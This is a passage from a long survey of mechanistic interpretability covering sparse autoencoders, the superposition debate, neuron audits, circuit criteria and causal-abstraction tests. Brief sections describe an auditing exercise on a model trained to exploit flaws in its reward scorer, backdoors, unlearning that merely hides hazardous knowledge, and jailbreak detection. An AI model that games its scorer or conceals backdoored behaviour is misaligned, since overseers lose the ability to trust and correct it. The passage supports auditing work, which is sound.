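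A dictionary never reproduces the activations exactly, so one can measure how much worse the model gets when it runs on the dictionary's output. Papers often reported that a dictionary recovered over 90% of the model's performance, but this percentage depends on the baseline. Suppose a model has a prediction error of 2, which rises to 3 with the dictionary in place and would rise to 13 with the layer's activations set to zero. The dictionary then recovers (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91%, of the loss, even though it increases the error by half. The denominator is large because zeroing out a whole layer ruins the model's predictions.

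In 2024, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq proposed a more demanding comparison. He estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model that performs as badly as the one with the dictionary inserted. Prediction error falls slowly as training computing power increases, so a small rise in error can be equivalent to losing most of that computing power. The best result he knew of was OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4, which left a model equivalent to one trained with a tenth of the original computing power. He guessed that most dictionaries would score between a tenth and a hundredth, or worse. These figures are for a dictionary at a single layer, and tracing a circuit through several layers requires inserting several dictionaries.

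These estimates are rough because the right scaling curve is hard to find for most models. Even a good score would be weak evidence on its own. Bushnaq points out that the network's own neurons reproduce its activations perfectly, so a dictionary also has to be much sparser than the neurons to be useful.

The other kind of score, which measures how easy the entries are to describe, can be about as high for a network with random weights as for a trained one. Heap and colleagues (2025) found this by training SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They scored the entries by having a separate language model describe each one and then use the description to judge which passages would activate it.

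A random network still preserves some of the structure of the text, even though it has learned nothing. Each word produces its own pattern of activations, and most words are absent from most sentences, which is the kind of sparsity that an SAE exploits. An entry that responds to a single word is very easy to describe. However, Heap and colleagues found that entries from trained networks depended less on particular words, especially in later layers. The dictionaries of trained models therefore probably do contain more interesting entries, but the usual score doesn't reflect this. Researchers had treated a good description as a sign that they had found one of the units in which the network computes, and this experiment considerably weakened that inference.

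### Dictionaries against simpler methods

One reply to Bushnaq's estimate was that SAEs might be useful despite the lost performance, and that researchers should judge them by their practical uses. Google DeepMind's team published a test of this kind in March 2025. The task was to detect prompts from users who want help with something harmful, including kinds of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) not found in the training examples.

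The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to expect SAEs to do well here. A linear probe has thousands of adjustable weights and can fit accidental properties of its training examples. If an SAE's dictionary contains the model's own feature for harmful intent, a classifier that uses only that feature should generalize to new kinds of prompt much better than the probe does.

Instead, ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A classifier that used a single dictionary entry did clearly worse. Classifiers that combined a few entries came close on familiar prompts but fell behind on the new ones. The team suspected that its dictionaries' training data contained too little conversation, so it trained some on chat data, but this closed only about half of the gap.

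Other researchers reached similar conclusions with different tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared SAE-based probes with standard ones on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage, even in conditions that should favour a good dictionary, such as very few examples or wrong labels. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tested both steering and detection on two of Google's open Gemma models. Asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt worked best for steering, and SAEs were not competitive at either task.

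None of this rules out superposition. An SAE can fail because the theory is wrong or because training found a bad dictionary, and there is good evidence that the second happens. One known fault is feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", so that both should be active whenever "short" appears. Training penalizes active entries, so the SAE can reduce the penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" entry and leaving the general entry off. The general entry then looks easy to understand but misses some of the words it should detect, which is a serious defect in a safety monitor.

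The Google DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. By December 2025 the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering altogether, though it kept SAEs as one tool among others.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

SAEs have done better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so someone has to think of the concept first. Obeso and Ferrando, for example, came across the directions for known and unknown people by accident. Based on this pattern, Peng and colleagues (2025) recommended using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones.

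In another example, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, using a relative of the SAE that imitates the model's MLP blocks. They had expected the model to write the second line word by word and pick a rhyme at the end. Instead, entries for candidate rhymes, such as "rabbit", were already active before the line began. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a line that ended in "habit".

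The hidden-goal exercise is harder to interpret. Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and four teams tried to identify this goal. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. SAEs were among the methods that led to the answer, but the same teams could also search the training data, so it is unclear how much the SAEs added.

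These successes do little to confirm the superposition hypothesis. A dictionary of directions could be useful without matching how the network computes, just as an index can help a reader find the right page without reflecting how the author thought about the subject. To support the hypothesis, the dictionary's entries would have to be the variables that the network's circuits use.

### Elephants and their attributes

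Bushnaq gives a reason to think that no dictionary could contain all of those variables, even if every feature is a direction and training works perfectly. Imagine a model that knows a thousand animals and stores them in a space of fifty dimensions, where each dimension stands for an attribute such as size or furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants and read the elephant direction. Others work out whether a guest with allergies will have a problem, and read the furriness direction. The model therefore uses both kinds of feature, and one can write its activations **a** either way:

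**a** = Σ *c*ᵢ**f**ᵢ (a sum over 1,000 animals)

**a** = Σ *c′*ⱼ**f′**ⱼ (a sum over 50 attributes)

An SAE has to represent **a** as a single sum. If it includes both sets of features at their true values, the total is 2**a** instead of **a**. Halving every coefficient fixes the total, but then no coefficient has the value that the circuits read. If the dictionary contains only animals, a circuit that reads "size" will appear to have a thousand small connections, one for each animal. If it contains only attributes, the elephant circuit will look just as messy.

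A commenter objected that the animals in this example are just combinations of attributes, like the "red triangle" that a codebook shouldn't list separately from "red" and "triangle". Bushnaq replied that the elephant direction is special because the model has circuits that read it. This seems to me the right way to define a feature for anyone who wants to follow the computation, but whether real models have many such overlapping sets of features is an empirical question.

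He suggests reversing the order by first splitting the network's weights into simple circuits and then seeing which directions those circuits read and write.

### The founding examples, reread

Bushnaq questions the tool without disputing superposition. In October 2026 Cammarata questioned the evidence for superposition itself, including evidence he had helped produce.

In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah were studying InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread out into several dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of neurons that it mostly used for something else, so that a later layer could read it back. This became the standard illustration of superposition. But the explanation requires a later neuron to read the combination, and Cammarata now reports that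 none does. He also knows of no published circuit in which a feature is spread across neurons this way and then read back.

He has also revised his view of the neuron that responded to both cats and cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post...* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review.

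The retrained vision model provides a more systematic test. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense to the people who first studied it. Cammarata blames the weak tools of the time and the architecture, which he thinks made the later layers overflow. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

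Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by superposing features, neurons in the small versions should combine unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars, where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. This counts against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, though an image classifier has far fewer things to represent than a language model. Other people will also need to repeat the judgement of what is "easily interpretable".

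Cammarata attributes most neurons that still seem to do several things to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new uses during training, each related to an earlier one. One neuron in a model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic. Recursive generalization could explain too much, because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things. The idea can be tested only by watching the intermediate steps appear in order during training, which Cammarata says he did.

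His figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. They count neuron "poles", meaning the positive and negative activations of a neuron taken separately, since the two can have different uses:

| Cammarata's estimate | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

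An automated study that Cammarata began at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because they come from different models, tools and criteria. The criteria matter a great deal. A neuron in Qwen3-32B responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so the number of functions it has depends on how weak an activation one counts. Cammarata warns against treating the 90% as precise.

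### Better evidence about neurons

Some of the case for neurons predates his essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE entries do. Two of the researchers behind AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs performed poorly, also led this work.

The technical companion to Cammarata's essay tested whether people can describe neurons well enough to predict them. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A second model, given a neuron's description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activations with ones simulated from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair. Agents wrote text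 that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation test is the most informative of these because it checks the description against what the neuron does for the model. Distinguishing a passage from random text is much easier. However, the simulation covers only strong activations, and some neurons really are polysemantic, even by the paper's account.

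The paper's sparsity result also looks less impressive on closer inspection. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted it, the share of active neurons kept rose from about 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% when all the neurons were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed selective largely because the router, the component that chooses the experts, had already sorted the tokens. No one has yet checked whether this is also true of the Qwen model.

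Anthropic published its own reassessment, by Shone and Dunlap, in November 2026. They found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which makes them easier to follow than if each layer used a different code. Finally, they found that the neurons one must change to make a model get a fact wrong generally represent concepts related to that fact, so one can read the fact from several neurons together. Reading facts from individual neurons had seemed impossible because there are usually many such neurons.

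In the second part, Shone and Dunlap tried to use neurons for safety work without training anything. They, or sometimes a Claude agent, chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, just as SAE entries had been worse than probes at DeepMind. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. An engineer with good labels is therefore still better off training a classifier, but one who wants to steer a model may not need to train a dictionary, which takes a lot of compute.

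Neurons were also useful for comparing a model before and after further training. Shone and Dunlap used them to help an auditor find hidden behaviours, such as backdoors (responses that only a particular trigger sets off). They then examined "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead, through something resembling a backdoor. They did not need to settle what a feature is to reach this practical finding about safety.

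### What remains of superposition

Critics of Cammarata's essay mostly attacked its optimism. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of AxBench, called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

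Hilton's objection is compatible with nearly everything Cammarata reports. Someone could correctly describe every neuron in a model and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them work together to produce an answer.

A more direct defence of superposition is that the new evidence concerns the wrong part of the network. Superposition is different from neuron polysemanticity, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already described three ways neurons could be polysemantic without superposition, so clean neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026, *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*) thinks models compress features through superposition in the residual stream, but not in the MLP neurons.

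One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which Shone and Dunlap found the "John" neuron, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons. That makes 458,752 output vectors in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so most of them have to overlap with others.

Another reason is noise. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, which does little harm. But if 10,000 unrelated neurons fire with equal strength, their random overlaps with a given direction add up to about √10,000 × 0.016, or 1.6, which is more than the 1.0 that a single neuron writing along that direction would contribute. Real networks surely arrange their vectors better, and their neurons fire with different strengths. Still, noise might prevent a network from using superposition everywhere, and Linsefors doubts that correcting the errors would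 be worthwhile.

Superposition in the residual stream would still produce interference weights, which are misleading connections between unrelated features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even a perfect set of features would have them, because features have to communicate through the stream. They wrote two months before Cammarata's essay came out and assumed that neurons are polysemantic, but this part of their argument doesn't depend on that assumption, so replacing features with neurons would not remove the interference weights.

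testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern about the Goodfire results. The original case for interpretability was partly that models behave in unexpected ways in situations unlike their training data. Descriptions that predict neurons on ordinary text may not predict them there, and those are the situations in which a safety team most needs them.

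### Too little theory, or too little looking?

One could conclude from this history that researchers should have examined their concepts more closely before spending years on SAEs. They took good reconstruction scores as a sign of understanding without explaining why. They also tended to treat polysemantic neurons as evidence of superposition, although other explanations were available.

The other reading is that observation corrected the theory. Cammarata changed his mind after months of looking at neurons, and the most damaging results for SAEs came from experiments. But researchers also studied real networks in 2023. They rated neurons blind, gave the median neuron a 0, and concluded that the theory was right. Shone and Dunlap reached a different conclusion partly because they made the conceptual choice to look at what neurons contribute to the output.

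The first reading seems closer to the truth, though more definitions would probably not have helped. The field lacked people who worked out what the hypothesis predicted and checked the predictions that could fail. If the car circuit stored something, a later neuron should have read it. If dictionary entries were a model's own units, they should have generalised better than a probe, and a random network should have scored much worse. Researchers could have run most of these checks years earlier, at a small fraction of the cost of a dictionary with 34 million entries. Cammarata's 90% estimate now needs the same kind of check, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

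## When an explanation of a network is correct

Two groups of researchers each explained how the same model solves the same algorithmic task. Both explanations appeared valid, but they described incompatible mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to argue that researchers need systematic criteria for choosing between explanations.

A researcher who watches an attention head on a few dozen prompts can usually find a description that fits it, and several such descriptions together make a convincing explanation. The explanation can still be wrong, either because the proposed circuit contains the wrong parts or because the parts compute something other than what the researcher thinks. Researchers have developed separate tests for these two mistakes.

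### Testing the list of parts

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model ranks the right name, here "Mary", above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. They traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and proposed that these heads carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others then steer the "name mover" heads away from "John", so the name movers copy "Mary" to the output.

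Seeing what a circuit does by itself requires switching off the other heads. Setting their outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the usual average of those outputs. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each output with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name appears twice and keeps most of the rest. They left the MLP blocks running, and the model cannot do the task without them, so the circuit explains only part of the computation.

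They then proposed three criteria. Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit, and *F* a score for how strongly the model favours the right name when only certain parts are running.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to do the task as well as the whole model, so *F*(*C*) should be close to *F*(*M*). This criterion is narrower than the general sense of faithfulness, which is matching what the network computes, because it depends only on the output.

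**Completeness** requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. The test is to remove the same parts *K* from the circuit and from the model, and check that

|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|

is small for every possible *K* in the circuit. GPT-2 small shows why this is a separate requirement. It has "backup" name movers, which copy the name only when the regular name movers are off. A circuit without the backups could be perfectly faithful. But if we knock out the regular name movers, the backups in the full model take over, while the circuit has nothing to replace them with.

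**Minimality** requires every part *v* of the circuit to matter. For each *v* there should be some set *K* such that removing *v* in addition to *K* changes the score a lot:

|*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)|

Without this criterion, the entire model would qualify as the circuit, since it is trivially faithful and complete. The criterion includes the set *K* because some parts, such as the backup name movers, look useless until the regular name movers are removed.

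The circuit did much better on these criteria than a simpler one that was merely faithful, but it failed the hardest tests. Nobody can run all the tests, because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Later work replaced the informal checks with statistical ones. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined several published circuits and found that removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect.

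A circuit could pass all of these tests and the explanation of it could still be wrong. The criteria establish which heads matter, but not that any of them represents "this name appears twice". For example, the same study found that induction heads, known for continuing repeated patterns, helped to signal that a name was a duplicate. Someone who relied on the familiar label would have misunderstood their role in this circuit.

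### Testing the algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when an algorithm correctly describes a network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned it into a practical test. The test requires an algorithm with named intermediate variables and a map that assigns a set of the network's activations to each variable. The algorithm is a correct description if changing a variable in it always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

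Researchers make these changes with an interchange intervention. They run the network on a *source* input and record the activations at some location. They then run it on a *base* input, replacing the activations at that location with the recorded ones and letting the network finish.

Suppose a network adds three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. We hypothesize that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b* at some location and then adds *c*. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, replacing the base value of *S* with the source value gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the location holds *S*, the network should also output 12 when we run it on the base input and replace the activation at that location with the one from the source input.

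But an output of 12 isn't enough to confirm the hypothesis. The table shows what the network would output if the location held something else, for this source and for another.

| The location holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 9 |
| *b* | 9 | 11 |
| *c* | 9 | 12 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 14 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 17 |
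| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 20 |

The source (4, 5, 6) cannot show which two numbers the network adds first, because each of its numbers is 3 more than in the base. With (4, 7, 9), all eight possibilities give different outputs. Geiger and colleagues require agreement for every pair of inputs, which for three digits from 0 to 9 means a million pairs. One also has to test the location that is supposed to hold *c*. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested these hypotheses layer by layer on a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers.

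Real networks rarely agree with an algorithm on every pair, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (swaps after which the network's output equals the algorithm's) / (swaps tried)

An IIA of 90% therefore means that the algorithm correctly predicted the result of nine swaps in ten. This score should be compared with a baseline. If a variable has two values, the base and the source will share a value about half the time, and the swap should then change nothing, so an accurate network would score about 50% even at a location that doesn't affect its output.

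Unlike probes, interchange interventions show whether a network uses the information it contains. Geiger and colleagues compared two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with a known logical structure. The model based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88% right, and interchange interventions showed that it partly followed the tree-shaped algorithm behind the data. The other model, an older kind of network, got 46% right and showed no sign of following that algorithm.

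In that study, a variable had to correspond to a particular set of neurons or a whole vector. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) removed this restriction with distributed alignment search (DAS), a tool that came directly from a definition. DAS rotates the activation space, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back. It uses gradient descent to learn a rotation for which the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. The paper also found that a perfect score at one level can hide detail at another. A representation that perfectly matched "one word entails the other" turned out to consist of separate representations of the two words.

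*Causal Scrubbing*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a method for testing a hypothesis about a network. If the hypothesis is correct, certain activations can be replaced without changing the network's behaviour, so the method replaces them all and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. For example, if a location in the adding network holds only *a* + *b*, then on the input (1, 2, 3) we can give it the activations from (0, 3, 8), which has the same sum, and the output should still be 6. The parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can take their activations from any input. An interchange intervention tests whether the output changes as predicted, whereas causal scrubbing tests whether it stays the same, which makes scrubbing better at exposing something important that the hypothesis left out.

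*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) later described causal scrubbing, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering in terms of causal abstraction. This framework is the closest the field has to a common definition of a correct explanation, though *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still don't share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also objects that the strict definition counts an explanation as either correct or incorrect, when most are partly right.

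### How a flexible map can fake a match

DAS uses rotations because of the linear representation hypothesis. But some features seem to be nonlinear, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task.

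The proof, which we can follow with the adding network, relies on two properties of a layer. First, each input produces different activations there, so the activations contain complete information about the input. Second, for every possible answer, some activations at that layer would make the rest of the network give that answer.

Suppose the layer has two coordinates. We choose a map φ that gives every input a serial number and writes this number into both coordinates. The base (1, 2, 3) becomes (0.123, 0.123), and the source (4, 7, 9) becomes (0.479, 0.479). We then say that the first coordinate represents *S* = *a* + *b*, which is true in a sense, because anyone who knows the serial number can work out *a* + *b*.

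Next, we swap the first coordinate, which gives (0.479, 0.123). No ordinary input produces this mixed pair, so we can choose which activations the inverse of φ maps it to. According to the algorithm, the output should be 11 + 3 = 14, so we choose activations that make the network output 14. If we do this for every mixed pair, the IIA is 100%.

Someone who believes that the network adds *b* and *c* first can use the same trick. They declare that the first coordinate represents *b* + *c*, send the same mixed pair to activations that produce 16 + 1 = 17, and also get 100% for the same network. The map has done the addition, and the network only turns the activations it receives into an answer.

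The map has to be invertible, so we can never use the same activations twice. There are always enough, because all possible texts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as can the mixed pairs, while the activations that produce a given answer form a continuum, which is a larger infinity. The remaining assumptions are that the network solves the task and has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

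A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training would find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it would. They used the task with Mary and John and an algorithm whose single variable records whether the first or second name is repeated. They trained maps of different flexibility on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The most flexible maps reached almost 100% IIA even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. (SAEs had also received good description scores on random networks.) On a simpler task, in which a small network judges whether two equalities are both true or both false, the IIA with random weights was over 80%.

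Two other results are more encouraging. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, which is what one would want from a test. The flexible map's IIA was low on test sentences containing names absent from its training data. The map had apparently memorised facts about particular names, as the serial-number map does in an extreme form. But it worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary train-test split would not have revealed the problem.

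### One network, tens of thousands of explanations

A flexible map can make a wrong explanation look right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that rival explanations can also meet the usual criteria without such a map. They chose a network small enough that they could test nearly every possible explanation. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

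They first ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of those 85 circuits as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

One circuit can have hundreds of interpretations because a neuron can be read as more than one logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for the input 00, 0.4 for 01, 0.5 for 10 and 1.2 for 11. To treat it as a logic gate, we have to choose a cutoff above which it counts as "on". A cutoff of 0.2 makes it an OR gate, 0.45 makes it a copy of the first input, and 1 makes it an AND gate. Later neurons offer similar choices, so the number of possible interpretations multiplies.

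The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. Many algorithms compute XOR. One computes "*a* or *b*, but not both", and another computes "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*", which has different intermediate steps. With just two candidate algorithms, the researchers found 159 different ways to match one of them to the network with an IIA of 100%, including matches for both algorithms.

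As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. The search required circuits only to be faithful, and also requiring completeness and minimality might have eliminated many of the 85. A network with only four possible inputs also provides few ways to rule out an explanation. In the example above, a fifth input might have ruled out two of the three cutoffs. Consistent with this, networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues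 respond that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

There is some evidence that reasonable differences in method can lead to different explanations of the same behavior. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) repeatedly searched for the circuit behind one task in one language model, varying choices on which reasonable researchers might differ, such as how to switch off a component and which prompts to use. The circuits differed less than random circuits of the same size would have, with an instability of 0.27 against 0.42. But they scored only 0.015 on a measure of how far they agreed in what they do, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

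### Replies to the negative results

One way to avoid fake matches is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps if there is reason to think the features are linear. But researchers often don't know the shape of a representation, so they would be assuming part of what they want to find out.

Linear maps can also find an algorithm that a model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a normal English language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. Nothing reads this neuron, so it doesn't affect the output. The model also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. If we swap the activation along the diagonal halfway between the neuron's direction and the verb direction, a difference in gender between the base and the source also moves the activation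 along the verb direction. The model's algorithm can then appear to be "use *is* after *the man* and *are* after *the woman*".

The paper calls this a parasite feature. It requires only a direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, and both are common in real models. Using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, DAS found parasite features in pretrained models on a grammar task and two-digit addition. So even with linear maps, a high IIA is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that even perfect agreement between algorithm and network under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable.

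Another response is to accept that there are several explanations. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. If an explanation lets people predict and control a model, perhaps it doesn't need to be the only one. But the analogy works only if the rival explanations make all the same predictions, and rival circuits usually agree only on the tested inputs. An engineer can use either of two such circuits to predict the model's behaviour on similar inputs, but it matters which one is right if the circuits disagree about which attention heads to remove to delete a behaviour.

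Ayonrinde and Jaburi would instead choose among explanations as scientists choose among theories. They draw on several traditions in the philosophy of science for a list of "explanatory virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three especially important:

- **Simplicity** can mean having few parts, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation. These measures can rank explanations differently, and the field has not settled on one.
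- **Fruitfulness** is how well the explanation predicts data that the researcher didn't have when devising it.
- An explanation is **hard to vary** if no small edit to it would improve its fit to the data by more than it adds in complexity. Formally, it is a local maximum of log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*), where *k*(*E*) is the complexity of the explanation *E*.

They also want explanations to account for many things at once. They define *co-explanation* as

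log [ *P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, … | *E*) / (*P*(*x*₁ | *E*) × *P*(*x*₂ | *E*) × …) ]

Suppose an explanation gives each of two behaviours a probability of 1/2 but implies that a model will have both or neither, because both depend on the same heads. It then gives the pair a probability of 1/2, whereas two unrelated explanations would give 1/4. The ratio is 2, so the co-explanation is one bit. *Unification* is the same quantity averaged over all the data one might have observed. Circuit research does poorly by this standard, because most papers explain one behaviour with one circuit without examining which parts it shares with other circuits. Induction heads, which models reuse for many tasks, are an exception.

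The virtues give quite good reasons to reject the serial-number map. Its description is enormous because it needs an entry for every combination of inputs, and it predicts nothing about inputs that aren't on its list. The virtues help less with the XOR network, which has no further inputs on which the explanations could disagree. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. The virtues therefore seem more useful for rejecting bad explanations than for identifying the best one.

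Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that compact proofs are the most promising way to put the virtues into practice. In this approach, researchers turn an explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. Running the adding network on all 1,000 inputs would give its exact accuracy but require no understanding. A good explanation should guarantee almost as high an accuracy with much less computation, and Gross and colleagues (2024) found that more faithful explanations produced better guarantees. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for large models.

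### What an engineer should check

How much an engineer needs to check depends on what the explanation is for.

Users of a probe that flags harmful requests need it to predict well, but they don't need to know whether the model uses the same direction. They should still train the same kind of probe on a copy of the model with random weights, and on data with shuffled labels. If the probe scores nearly as well there, its score reflects the text or its own ability to memorise. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for memorisation in 2019. The test set should also differ from the training set in any feature the probe could exploit, such as names, topics or writing style. The flexible maps, for example, passed an ordinary test but failed on new names.

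To test whether a model *uses* a piece of information, the engineer should choose base and source inputs for which rival hypotheses predict different outputs, as with (4, 7, 9) in the table above. Because of parasite features, I would also try to fit an algorithm that the model certainly doesn't use, such as one in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural. If the same kind of map gets a high IIA for that algorithm, a high IIA for the favoured one is little evidence that the model uses it.

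Repeating the search for a circuit is worthwhile before removing or editing it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. It draws new samples, finds the circuit again each time and measures the overlap, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each and 60 in common have an overlap of 60/140, or 43%. *CIRCUS* (2026) varies the settings of the search and sorts the connections by how often they recur, so that an engineer can concentrate on those that appear almost every time. CIRCUS has been tried only on fairly small models and short factual prompts.

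Tests of the circuit should also include different versions of the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took GPT-2 circuits for sentences like the one about Mary and John and tested them on sentences with a third name or with filler text. A circuit found on two-name sentences had a faithfulness close to zero on those sentences and far below zero on both variants. An engineer who wants to delete a behaviour should also test completeness, because the model may have backups that activate only after the deletion.

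A bad score can be misleading too. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), when a circuit scores poorly on a single prompt, the cause is usually how the metric responds to the mixture of strong and weak connections, not a missing important connection. Adding connections until the score improves may therefore not improve the explanation.

No single control covers every kind of evidence. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examined three kinds of evidence that a model's explanations of itself reflect its internal workings. Each had a different problem, and a control designed for one would have missed the problem with another. The researchers caught all three problems because they had chosen the controls before seeing the data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) adds that beating a random baseline shows only that a finding isn't empty. Supporting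 a specific explanation requires testing another of its predictions.

Safety teams should be most careful when they find nothing. If an auditor sees no sign of a hidden goal in a model, the method may be too weak to detect one. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends working out the smallest effect the method could have detected and reporting it with the result. It also recommends positive controls, which are cases where the effect is known to be present. The auditor could use a model like the one in Anthropic's hidden-goal exercise as a positive control.

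## What it would mean to understand a whole network

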